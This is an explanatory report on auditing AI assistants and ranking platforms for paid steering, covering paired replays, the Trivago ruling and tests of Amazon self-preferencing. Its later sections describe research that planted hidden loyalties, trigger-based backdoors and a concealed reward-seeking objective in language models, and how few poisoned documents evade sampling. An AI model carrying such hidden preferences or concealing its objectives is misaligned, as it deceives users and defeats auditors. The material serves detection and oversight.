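The role a prompt assigns to the assistant may matter as well as the sponsor line. According to Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) varied the party a shopping agent worked for and found that the assigned role induced a bias towards sponsors. Maier and colleagues tried something similar from the user's side by asking the model to drop its role at the booking site and act as an independent adviser. The average rate of sponsored picks fell from 46.9% to 20.1%, though two of the ten models hardly changed. A replay should therefore test the prompt's description of the assistant's job separately from its list of sponsors.

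Removing one commercial input at a time can also mislead. For example, a site might filter out cheap unsponsored flights and also instruct its assistant to favour sponsors. If investigators delete only the instruction, the assistant can still recommend only sponsored flights, so the instruction appears to have no effect. It is better to remove every known commercial input first and then restore them one by one.

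The replay must cover the whole conversation, because the steering might come before the recommendation. Li tested this with invented products and simulated users. One model asked the user a question about their preferences, and a separate recommender, which was not told who the sponsor was, used the reply to choose between two products. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions, and in 70% when the questioner was told to ask about that product's strength and leave out its rival's. The user ended up with a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform benefited from the sponsored product, changed nothing.

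When the commercial input enters only at earlier steps of a conversation, investigators who replay just the last step will find no such input to remove. If they replay the full conversation without it and the assistant asks a different question, the user's recorded reply no longer fits. They then need a simulated user, and the deployer can argue that real customers would have replied differently.

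A replay can also help measure what the steering costs users. *A Cue's Hidden Price* expresses the effect of a marketing cue as the price premium it can offset. Suppose that, without the sponsor line, an assistant is equally likely to recommend two equivalent pairs of headphones when both cost $100. With the line, it is equally likely to recommend them when the sponsored pair costs $118 and the other still costs $100. The line therefore offsets an $18 premium. This figure also depends on how strongly price affects the model's recommendations, so it will be very large for a model that almost ignores price, even if the line has a modest influence.

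### How many queries a test needs

Compelled access usually comes with a limit on queries, and pairing makes those queries go further. Suppose investigators want to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in how often an assistant recommends a paying brand. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If they send unrelated queries with and without the commercial input, the number they need in each group is:

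n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.35, n is about 1,370 queries per condition, or 2,740 in total.

With matched pairs, the answer depends on d, the share of pairs in which the two answers disagree about the paying brand, and on e, the difference to detect:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − e²))² / e²

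If the commercial input causes the paying brand to gain a recommendation in 10% of pairs and lose one in 5%, then 15% of pairs disagree and e is 0.05. Investigators would need about 470 pairs, or 940 queries.

Investigators can analyse the results with McNemar's test, which uses only pairs with different outcomes. Maier and colleagues applied it to 1,000 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair followed a request for a table. In 465 pairs, only the ordinary answer recommended the sponsored flight, and in 6 pairs only the answer with the table did. If the request had no effect, each of these 471 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 465 to 6 would be practically impossible.

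| Rise to detect | Unpaired queries per group | Pairs if 15% disagree | Pairs if 30% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 120 | 230 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 470 | 940 |
| 30% to 32% | 8,390 | 2,940 | 5,880 |

Pairing saves fewer queries when an assistant's answers vary from one run to the next, as ChatGPT's do. If the two answers in a pair were no more alike than answers to unrelated queries, 44% of pairs would disagree and investigators would need about 1,380 pairs, so pairing would save nothing. Investigators should therefore first send a small set of queries twice, unchanged. The share of those pairs that disagree gives a realistic minimum for d.

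The formula also assumes that every pair uses a different request. The earlier plan for 4,000 queries uses 250 shopping requests, with two versions of each and eight repetitions. This yields 2,000 pairs, but pairs from the same request resemble one another. If the correlation between their differences is 0.3, the 2,000 pairs are equivalent to 2,000 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 645 independent pairs, which is enough to detect a five-point rise. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 444, which is slightly too few.

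### Choosing the analysis in advance

If the commercial interest affects none of 20 brands, an investigator who tests each one separately at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each brand is tested at 0.25%. Detecting the five-point rise would then take about 890 pairs per brand instead of 470. A single test of whether paying brands as a group gain from the commercial input needs far fewer queries.

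Maier and colleagues' results on customers' status are much stronger evidence of a general pattern than evidence against any one model. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier customers. If status had no effect, the chance that all ten gaps would point the same way would be only about 0.002. Three of the gaps were individually significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.008, 0.027 and 0.034, but none would pass a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, which requires 0.005.

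Investigators can guard against the charge of choosing a convenient result by registering the analysis before they begin, as Salvi and colleagues did for their e-book experiments. The plan should specify the queries, the main comparison, the rules for coding and excluding answers, and the number of pairs. Setting the number in advance matters because stopping as soon as a result looks significant makes false positives more likely. Checking the data at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at any of them if the result is significant, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

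Publishing the plan would let the deployer prepare for the test. Investigators can instead give the court or the company a cryptographic hash of the plan and reveal the text after the test. The hash proves that they did not change the plan.

### Checking the replay against what users saw

Both halves of a matched pair run on the same copy of the system, so a flaw in the copy will not usually create a difference between them. But a flaw could make the measured difference unlike the one users experienced. A live web search can return pages that did not exist when the user asked, and the copy may lack the user's earlier conversations. Investigators should therefore give the model the stored search results and the conversation history from the logs.

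Investigators who replay logged queries with nothing changed should decide how large a mismatch with the old answers they can tolerate, because a small test could miss a large mismatch and find no significant difference. If 15% of the answers disagree with the logs about the paying brand, 470 replayed queries give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, which is uncomfortably close to a suspected effect of five points. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 1,440 queries. Each check needs only one new query, since the log already contains the other answer.

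Old models can be hard to obtain without a preservation order. Maier and colleagues could access only two of the four OpenAI models in the original flight study, and they suspect that OpenAI had since changed the model behind the name GPT-4o.

The software that reads the answers needs checking too. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the language model that classified the answers ran out of space before it gave a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored picks was 4.7% when they expected about 65%. After they fixed such faults, three judges still put the rate for the same 1,000 answers at 47%, 65% and 71%. With all three, the rate fell below 2% with the request for a table, so the choice of judge affected how large the drop was but not whether there was one. An investigator who plans to report a precise figure should have people check a sample of the classifications from both halves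 of the pairs, without telling them which half each answer came from.

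## Testing the company's own logs and ranking code

Investigators who obtain a company's ranking code and stored records can test for steering without querying the system. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), used such evidence against the hotel comparison site Trivago. Trivago had advertised on Australian television that it made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". The ACCC sued in August 2018 and won in January 2020. An appeal court upheld the result that November, and in 2022 the trial judge ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

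### How Trivago chose the top offer

For each hotel, Trivago collected offers from booking sites such as Expedia. It displayed one offer in large green text, three others in smaller text, and the rest behind a "More Deals" button. A booking site paid Trivago whenever someone clicked its offer, whether or not that person booked a room. Each site chose its bid per click, and these cost-per-click payments were Trivago's main source of revenue.

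According to the Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), Trivago's algorithm calculated a composite score for every offer and showed the highest-scoring one in green. The most important inputs were the price, the bid and a multiplier on the bid that Trivago called the priority modifier. The formula had no input for breakfast, free cancellation or any other feature of the room. The algorithm also filtered out offers whose bid was below a set minimum and offers that would probably earn Trivago too little.

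The exact formula is confidential, but a simplified version shows how it could work:

score = 300 − price + 10 × bid

Suppose four booking sites offer the same room and the minimum bid is A$0.20.

| Booking site | Price | Bid | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A$200 | A$0.50 | 105 | Second |
| B | A$202 | A$1.20 | 110 | Top offer |
| C | A$240 | A$1.50 | 75 | Third |
| D | A$190 | A$0.10 | None | Filtered out |

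Site B ranks above site A only because it bid more, so a traveller who books the top offer pays A$2 more. The filter does more harm, because without it site D would have scored 111 and come first, saving the traveller A$12.

### What the experts agreed on

Each side hired a computer science expert, Mr Bajanov for the ACCC and Professor Parkes for Trivago. They analysed Trivago's records of offers in four capital cities on three days between December 2017 and April 2018, and agreed on these figures:

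| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Listings with a top offer dearer than the cheapest one | 66.8% |
| Listings with a top offer at the cheapest price | 33.2% |
| Listings with a top offer within 1% of the cheapest price, including equal prices | 63.1% |
| Listings with a top offer within 10% of the cheapest price, including equal prices | 88.7% |
| Listings with a top offer that had the highest bid | 56% |
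| Dearer top offers with a higher bid than the cheapest offer | 95.9% |

Two-thirds of Trivago's top offers were not the cheapest, but almost two-thirds were either the cheapest or within 1% of it. The ACCC could cite the first figure and Trivago the second. In about 30% of listings, the top offer cost up to 1% more than the cheapest, which is at most A$2 on a A$200 room. In about 11%, it cost over 10% more. An investigator should therefore report both how often prices differ and by how much.

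The 95.9% figure is strong evidence that the bids caused the differences. A high price lowered an offer's score, so a more expensive offer could come first only if another input offset its price. Parkes accepted that the bid best explained the choice in these cases, adding that "it kind of has to be". The priority modifier was the main explanation in only 2% to 8% of listings, depending on the city and date.

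The records included offers that the algorithm had filtered out, but no field showed which offers had appeared on the page. The 66.8% therefore includes listings where the traveller could not see the cheaper offer. It is the right figure for judging whether Trivago found the best price, but it does not separate the filter's effect from the score's. Investigators should ask for a field that records whether the site displayed each offer. The judge found that the filter alone was enough to make the advertised promise misleading.

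### Two meanings of a factor's importance

The experts disagreed most about whether price or the bid was more important in choosing the top offer.

Bajanov trained a gradient boosting model on the records to predict which offer came top. This machine-learning method also estimates how much each input contributes to the prediction. The bid accounted for 52.9% to 59.2% of the total estimated contribution, depending on the day, and the price for only 0.7% to 1.0%.

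Parkes took Trivago's formula with its actual weights, changed the inputs, and measured the effect on the choice of top offer. By this method, price accounted for 45.5% to 60.0% of the importance, the bid for 33.8% to 44.8%, and the priority modifier for 4.0% to 13.3%.

The simplified formula shows how both results can be correct. Site B's price is A$2 higher than site A's, which lowers its score by two points, but its bid is A$0.70 higher, which raises its score by seven. The bid therefore explains why B beat A. However, raising B's price by 10% would reduce its score to 89.8 and lose it the top position, while cutting its bid by 10% would leave it with 108.8, still enough to win. The formula is very sensitive to price, but the bid decides the winner because the leading offers cost almost the same.

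Parkes compared this to renting a flat in his neighbourhood. Landlords there charge similar rents because nobody visits an overpriced flat. A model fitted to which flats people choose might therefore give natural light more weight than rent, even though rent matters so much that landlords can't let it vary. In his first report, Bajanov had used sprinting to explain his approach. A runner's age may explain much of the difference in times across a large group but may not explain who wins, because most of the group were never fast enough to compete.

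Parkes described the bid as a tiebreaker between similarly priced offers. The judge doubted that this description fit when the top offer was substantially more expensive than the cheapest one.

The experts eventually agreed that each method was valid for its own question. Bajanov's method explained the results Trivago's site had produced, and Parkes's showed how they would change if prices or bids did. The judge decided he did not have to choose between the methods, because both could help him decide whether Trivago had misled people. Even by Parkes's method, the bid was the second most important factor.

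Trivago argued on appeal that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it was based on the algorithm's results, without using its code. The appeal judges rejected this argument in the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), saying that Trivago had given no convincing reason why an expert could not draw conclusions about an algorithm from its results. The ruling is useful for investigators who receive logs before code. Bajanov began without Trivago's weights and had to estimate them from the data.

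Trivago also argued that the ACCC had to prove that Trivago chose top offers *primarily* by the bid. The appeal judges held that it was enough that the algorithm gave the bid significant weight and that many top offers were neither the cheapest nor better in some other way. An investigator should therefore avoid alleging that payment was the main factor if the law only requires proof that it was a significant one.

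Neither expert's percentages give the share of listings in which payment changed the top offer. A bid with 40% of the importance might change the winner in 10% of listings or in 60%. Investigators with the code can find that share by replaying the listings with equal bids and no filter. They can then compare the prices of the old and new winners.

### The defence that bids signal quality

Trivago argued that a high bid was a sign of a better offer. Travellers are more likely to book an attractive room, and a booking site can afford to pay more for a click that is more likely to lead to a booking. If Trivago was right, bids reflected features that the algorithm did not otherwise measure, and the more expensive offers at the top might have been worth the extra money.

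On three days in July and August 2019, Parkes searched Trivago for rooms and found 85 listings whose top offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest offer displayed. He compared the two offers in each listing on free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, free breakfast and the option to pay at the hotel. They differed on at least one of these features in 87% of cases, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer. Since the algorithm ignored these features, Parkes concluded that the bids must carry information about them.

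The judge rejected the defence for several reasons. Neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids. Parkes had not estimated what the extra features were worth, so he could not show that a more expensive offer was better value. He had also compared the top offer only with displayed offers, leaving out any cheaper ones that the filter had removed.

Trivago's economist, Mr Smith, explained why high bids might indicate quality, but he had not checked this with data or examined the algorithm. He also gave reasons for bidding high that had nothing to do with the room, such as the booking site's profit margin. Suppose one site turns 4% of clicks into bookings and earns A$20 per booking. It can afford to bid up to A$0.80 per click. Another site turns 3% of clicks into bookings but earns A$40 per booking, so it can afford to bid up to A$1.20. The second site can outbid the first even though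 travellers find its offers less attractive.

Trivago also made an argument about the priority modifier, which depended heavily on a "landing page score". The company had told booking sites that this score measured the quality of their web pages. But no Trivago employee gave evidence, and neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated the score. Even if the description was accurate, a well-designed booking page does not improve the hotel room. The appeal judges said Smith's evidence was at best "purely theoretical", and noted that Trivago had not given Parkes everything he needed to analyse the algorithm fully.

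The defence might have succeeded with better evidence. The booking sites could have explained how they set bids and provided their margins and booking rates. An expert could then have tested whether higher bids went with better terms for the same hotel and night, including among the offers that Trivago filtered out. The expert would also have needed to estimate what the better terms were worth to travellers. If travellers typically pay A$15 for breakfast, for example, an otherwise identical offer that includes it is a better deal only if it costs less than A$15 extra.

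Trivago could also have examined its booking records. If high bids are a sign of better rooms, then among top offers that are 5% more expensive than the cheapest, those with high bids should lead to more bookings per click than those with low bids. This would still be imperfect evidence, because an easy-to-use booking page can also raise the booking rate.

### Measuring the cost to travellers

In the penalty case, the two sides used Trivago's click records to estimate what the rankings had cost. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) reports that travellers clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times between December 2016 and September 2019. Of those clicks, 93% were on the top offer, and about 57 million were on top offers that were not the cheapest.

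Trivago earned about A$92 million from clicks on the more expensive top offers. If the same travellers had clicked on the cheapest offer instead, it would have earned A$53–58 million less. The ACCC's penalty announcement describes A$58 million as the fees Trivago received from these clicks, but in the judgment it is the upper estimate of the extra revenue.

The travellers' loss was harder to calculate, because Trivago knew which clicks had led to bookings only for the booking sites that shared this information. On those sites, 2.96% of clicks produced a booking. The two sides estimated that travellers had paid about A$37 million more than they would have paid for the cheapest offers. Expedia's records showed that 18.94% of the value of bookings made through Trivago had been refunded, which reduced the estimate to about A$30 million. If the 2.96% booking rate applied to all 57 million clicks,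 the extra cost averaged roughly A$22 per booking before refunds.

This estimate may be too high because Trivago had no complete record of the room type or amenities in each offer. The judge still inferred that nearly all of the A$30 million was a real loss, since most of these travellers would have chosen the cheapest offer if they had known about it.

The two sides also disagreed about how much Trivago had gained. Trivago applied its 3.25% profit margin to the extra revenue and estimated its benefit at about A$1.7 million. The judge considered both revenue and profit relevant. The penalty he imposed was about half the A$90 million minimum the ACCC wanted and three times the maximum Trivago proposed.

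The code and records proved that payment affected the rankings, that travellers lost money and that Trivago's design was responsible. They were much weaker evidence of what Trivago's managers knew. The judge found that the company had designed the algorithm and website intentionally, not by accident, but he doubted that the evidence was enough to establish the ACCC's claims about the company's state of mind.

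### Two economic tests for biased rankings

Trivago ranked offers for the same hotel, so price was a natural standard for judging its rankings. Rankings of different products are harder to judge. A shop might put its own batteries above a rival's because it earns more from them or because customers prefer them. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, compare two ways to tell these explanations apart. They define a ranking as biased if it places favoured products higher than the interests of consumers and sellers justify.

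**Conditioning on observables** means comparing the positions of products that look equally good in the data. Investigators fit an equation such as:

position = a + b × observed quality + c × price + ψ × own brand

"Own brand" is 1 for the shop's products and 0 for the others. Position 1 is the top of the page, so a negative ψ means the shop's products rank closer to the top than their price and measured quality predict.

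Suppose that all the batteries in a shop's search results cost the same. Other brands' batteries appear at position 20 on average if they have 4.5 stars and 30 if they have 4.0. The shop's own batteries average positions 14 and 24. The own-brand advantage is six places at each rating, so ψ is −6. Comparing the overall averages, without accounting for ratings, could give a different answer. If 80% of the shop's batteries have 4.5 stars but only 40% of the others do, the overall averages are 16 and 26. That is a gap of ten places, four of which come from the better ratings of the shop's batteries.

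An **outcome-based test** compares how well products perform in the same position. If the shop ranks all products by their appeal to customers, its own batteries should sell about as well at position 5 as other brands do at that position and price. If other brands sell 100 packs a week there and the shop's own sell 70, the shop has given a good position to a product that customers want less.

To convert this gap into places in the ranking, investigators have to separate a product's appeal from the effect of its position. Suppose that moving any battery from position 5 to position 10 cuts its sales by 20%. A rival that sells 56 packs at position 10 would sell 70 at position 5, the same number the shop's own battery sells there. The shop's battery therefore belongs at about position 10, so the bias is five places. Investigators can best measure the effect of position with an experiment that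 shuffles the results, which the company may already have run.

Economists originally developed outcome tests to study discrimination. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, points out that an auditor of hiring rarely sees everything an employer considered. The auditor can instead compare how well the people who were hired perform in the job. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) extends the idea to rankings and corrects for the effect of position.

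### What unmeasured quality does to each test

Suppose the shop's batteries last longer than their star ratings suggest, and customers know it. An unbiased system might rank them six places higher than other batteries with the same ratings, and an investigator who compares positions would wrongly call that gap bias. But if customers dislike something about the shop's batteries that the ratings don't capture, an unbiased system would rank them lower than their ratings predict. Favouritism could then lift them back to the predicted position, and the investigator would find no gap.

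The outcome-based test avoids both mistakes because customers' choices already reflect the unmeasured quality. Longer-lasting batteries that deserve position 5 will sell as well as other products in that position, while unpopular ones will sell less.

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated markets in which the platform saw two measures of quality but the researcher saw only one. Comparing positions gave the right answer in 78% of cases, and the outcome-based test did so in 98%. When there was no bias, comparing positions was right only 13% of the time. The 13% figure depends heavily on the simulation's design, since only one in seven settings had no link between ownership and the hidden quality. The simulation also assumed that position affects sales equally for every product, which favours the outcome-based test.

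That assumption can fail. If the shop adds a "best choice" badge to its own batteries, the badge might raise their sales at position 5 from 70 packs to 100. The batteries would then sell as well as other brands there, and investigators using the outcome-based test would wrongly clear the shop. An AI assistant can cause the same problem by describing a favoured product more persuasively. Sales also don't reflect faults that customers discover only after buying. Investigators can partly correct for both problems by using refunds or repeat orders as the outcome and comparing only products that the shop presented in the same way.

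### Evidence from Amazon and Spotify

Investigators have often run these tests on Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited frequent US Amazon shoppers and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They collected 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people. Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products. When the researchers controlled for price, reviews, delivery speed, availability and relevance to the search, the advantage fell to 3.8 places. By the same measure, the advantage for paid advertisements was about 6.6 places.

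The controls reduced the gap because Amazon's products tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. Farronato and colleagues could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they caution that these rates might justify the higher positions of Amazon's products. Amazon's logs contain these rates, so investigators with a subpoena could test whether they explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers also point out that their results do not show that shoppers were worse off.

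Other researchers have reached different conclusions. One of the two studies in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) applied both tests to eight samples of Amazon data. Comparing positions produced one statistically significant result in Amazon's favour, and the outcome-based test produced none.

The two tests can also disagree about the size or even the direction of a bias. Reimers and Waldfogel studied Amazon's daily page of discounted e-books, which includes books from Amazon's own publishing business. Amazon's books ranked about five places better than similar books from other publishers. But at the same position they sold only half as many copies, which suggests a much larger bias. Using a fuller model of customer demand, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated an advantage of about 24 places. They estimated that this bias reduced the benefit to customers by 3.3%, so even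 a large bias in ranking may do fairly little harm. They call these estimates illustrative, partly because they had to infer sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks.

Two tests of Spotify's playlists of new music gave conflicting evidence on whether Spotify favoured the major record labels, which owned shares in the company. The labels' songs ranked 1.2 places better than their measured characteristics predicted, which suggests favouritism. At the same position, however, they attracted 44% more streams than independent songs, which suggests that Spotify had ranked them too low. The data covered streams only for songs in each country's top 200, so the researchers had to assign a figure to the rest. An investigator who ran only one of the tests could have confidently reported the opposite conclusion from one who ran only the other.

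Investigators can also deal with unmeasured quality by looking at how rankings change over time. Waldfogel's *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024) analysed more than 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. In September 2023, the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which bars it from ranking its own products more favourably than similar ones. About two months later, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from around 30 places to 20, while other major brands' positions did not change. Customers' opinion of a brand rarely changes that quickly, so the fall suggests that Amazon had changed how it treated its own products.

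The cause is less certain, because the fall also occurred outside the European Union and the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the designation. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, its position worsened by only about two places. Most of the fall therefore came from a change in which Amazon products appeared. Amazon may have changed its algorithm to leave some of them out, or stopped selling them. Investigators could tell which from Amazon's catalogue records and the history of its ranking code.

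## Training-data discovery: finding what the model was taught

Trivago's formula contained a bid, so experts could measure the bid's effect. A language model that learned to favour partners during training may have no such term to measure or remove, so investigators have to inspect its training data.

### Four ways to teach a preference

Suppose a travel company wants its assistant to recommend hotels that pay it commission. The most direct method is to train the model to imitate example answers that recommend those hotels. The evidence would be conversations in which the assistant picks a partner hotel although another fits the request better, or the instructions for writing those conversations. Another language model often writes them, in which case the instructions are a prompt.

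*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, including subtle self-promotion, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones was enough to plant each behaviour. It also planted the same behaviours with 40,000 documents that only described a fictional model behaving that way. Investigators should therefore look for text that describes the assistant as loyal to partners, as well as for answers that show that loyalty.

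In the second method, human raters follow written guidelines to choose the better of two answers to the same request. A guideline such as "if both answers are acceptable, choose the one with a partner hotel" would be strong evidence, and so would messages correcting raters who chose otherwise. If a language model does the rating, its prompt serves as the guidelines.

Companies also train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores to train the assistant. A company could add a commercial bonus to the score:

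reward = predicted rating + b × partner

Here "partner" is 1 if the answer recommends a partner and 0 otherwise. If an answer recommending an independent hotel has a predicted rating of 0.80, one recommending a partner has 0.75, and the bonus b is 0.10, the partner answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. In one common training method, the assistant writes several answers to each request and learns to produce more like those that score above their average. A small bonus can therefore have a large effect when the answers are about equally good. The evidence of a bonus would be a line of code or a setting, perhaps with a neutral name such as "ecosystem value".

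Finally, a company can reward the model when users click or buy. A reward proportional to commission would be plain evidence of a commercial input. A seemingly neutral reward for any completed booking may also favor partners. If the company can record bookings only at partner hotels, recommending an independent hotel never earns a reward, and the model learns to avoid it. Investigators should ask which products the company can track as well as how it calculates the reward.

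Rater guidelines and reward definitions are the best place to start because they are short. Guidelines may run to dozens of pages and a reward definition to a few hundred lines of code, while reading a million training examples at 30 seconds each would take about four years of full-time work. Guidelines and reward definitions also show what the company was trying to achieve, whereas a single training example that praises a partner hotel may only reflect that the hotel is good.

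### Searching the data

Investigators can begin by listing search terms from the company's contracts and advertising records, including brands, products, web domains, the codes in commission links and any internal names for partners. They should search for these terms in the training examples, raters' comments and the labels attached to each dataset. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a court-approved protocol required OpenAI to run a similar search of two samples of chat logs, each with five million rows, for the names and domains of the publishers suing it.

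A partner's name will usually appear many times for innocent reasons, so investigators should next compare partners with similar rivals. Suppose the data contains 2,000 pairs of answers in which one recommends a partner hotel and the other a rival, and raters preferred the partner's answer in 62% of them. The partner hotels may be better. To check, investigators can replace the names with "hotel A" and "hotel B" in 400 of the pairs and ask new raters, who have not seen the company's guidelines, to judge them. If the new raters prefer the partner's answer only 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points, quality does not explain the original preference. The hotels' reputations might still explain it, so investigators should repeat the comparison with well-known hotels that do not pay the company.

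Some training examples teach a preference without naming the company that benefits. An answer might advise travellers to insist on a "flexible stay guarantee" that only partner hotels offer. Clustering software can help find these examples by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping those with similar numbers. A cluster of 4,000 answers with nearly the same closing advice deserves a closer look, especially if the same team added them all in the week a contract began.

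Investigators can also send the same queries to the versions of the model from before and after the company added a suspect dataset. If the partners' share of recommendations rises from 30% to 38%, the dataset is a plausible cause, but companies often change several things between versions. The best evidence would come from a comparison with a version the company trained in the same way but without that dataset. Engineers often run such comparisons to decide whether new data is useful, so the demand for documents should mention them.

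Access to the model's internals allows the comparison to go further. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a technique that runs both versions on ordinary text, averages the difference in their internal activity and translates the average into words. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an AI agent using this kind of comparison inferred the subject of the added training data significantly more accurately than methods that only questioned the model. Under subpoena-level access, the company's engineers would have to run the comparison while an independent expert watched.

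### How much a random sample can miss

Investigators who do not know what to search for can read a random sample. If they read a fraction f of the data, and it contains k planted documents, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 250 documents were planted in the training data, a 1% sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them. With 20 planted documents, the chance drops to 18%. The figure of 250 comes from research on a different problem. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a finding that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

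The reviewer must also recognise the document. Lamerton and Roger tested this on data that taught a model to encourage extreme acts in support of a particular politician. They gave an AI reader, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each was. When 12.5% of a dataset was planted, the reader gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of them planted. When 3.1% was planted, it gave its top rating to three, one of them planted. One correct flag is enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 from the 12.5% dataset would contain about 12 planted conversations on average, so the reader gave its top rating to only about 40% of them.

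The table shows the chance of finding at least one planted document if a reviewer recognises all of them or only 40%.

| Planted documents | 1% sample, all recognised | 1% sample, 40% recognised | 10% sample, all recognised | 10% sample, 40% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 33% | Over 99% | 98% |
| 20 | 18% | 8% | 88% | 56% |

The recognition rate for commercial steering could be much lower than 40%, because recommending a partner hotel looks like ordinary advice, whereas Lamerton and Roger's planted conversations encouraged violence and sabotage. But a commercial preference may take far more than 250 examples to teach. In the same study, a fixed trigger phrase worked reliably after fewer than 900 examples, but the more complicated loyalty required a training set of about 60,000 examples.

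Reviewers are more likely to find planted examples by reading a sample from the relevant topic than by reading a larger sample of the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has a million examples, of which 20,000 concern travel, including all 20 planted ones. A reviewer who reads 10,000 examples chosen at random from the whole dataset has an 18% chance of seeing a planted one, while a reviewer who reads 2,000 chosen at random from the travel examples has an 88% chance.

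A clean sample can also miss a lot of suspicious material. If none of 3,000 random examples looks suspicious, investigators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the examples in the dataset are ones they would recognise as suspicious. In a dataset of a million, that could still be almost 1,000 examples.

### Tracing an answer to its examples

Instead of reading the data, investigators might start from a suspicious answer and ask which examples caused it. Influence functions are the best-known method. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if the company removed one example and trained the model again. The usual score is:

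influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that text changes with each of the model's weights. The score is high when learning from the example moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. H adjusts for the curvature of the model's overall error in each direction. It is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

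In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions can find the text that taught a model a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They trained one model with the sentences containing it and another without them, then identified what only the first had learned. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. For another, at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found it every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten contained the fact.

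The misses were often related to the right answer. When the researchers traced facts about two things, such as Paris being the capital of France, in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two. An investigator who traces a recommendation for a headphone brand may similarly get pages that mention the brand or headphones, with no evidence that those pages taught the model its preference. The models in this experiment were small, but tracing has had similar problems with larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

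Investigators can learn more by asking why the model recommended this brand instead of a rival. They can calculate each training example's influence on both answers and subtract one score from the other, which removes some of the text that is only about headphones. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, this contrast was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns.

The only direct check is to remove the suspect examples and retrain the model. This took about 5,700 GPU hours for the grammar experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), and a commercial model would need far more. The result can also be misleading. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting certain facts, accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points, partly because the models could infer the answers from related text. So if a preference remains after the suspect examples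 are removed, those examples may still have contributed to it.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the tracing method that supports their claim and ignore the others. Investigators should therefore choose their methods in advance, as with paired queries. Tracing is currently useful for deciding which training examples to read first, but it is too unreliable to prove that a particular dataset caused a recommendation.

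### Tests on models with planted behaviours

To measure how much different kinds of access help investigators, researchers have planted a behaviour in a model and asked others to find it. The best-known test is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

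An investigator with a subpoena has intermediate access, with the training data but not free use of the weights. The three successful teams had both, so the game cannot show how a team with only the data would have done. The training data in the game also contained documents describing the reward models' errors, and such documents are easier to find than examples that only demonstrate a behaviour.

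The newer benchmarks test more models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and gave an AI investigator different tools for questioning them or examining their internals. The investigator made ten guesses about each model's planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Lamerton and Roger varied how much their auditors knew about the politician the model would support and when it would do so.

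| Test | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | All three teams succeeded |
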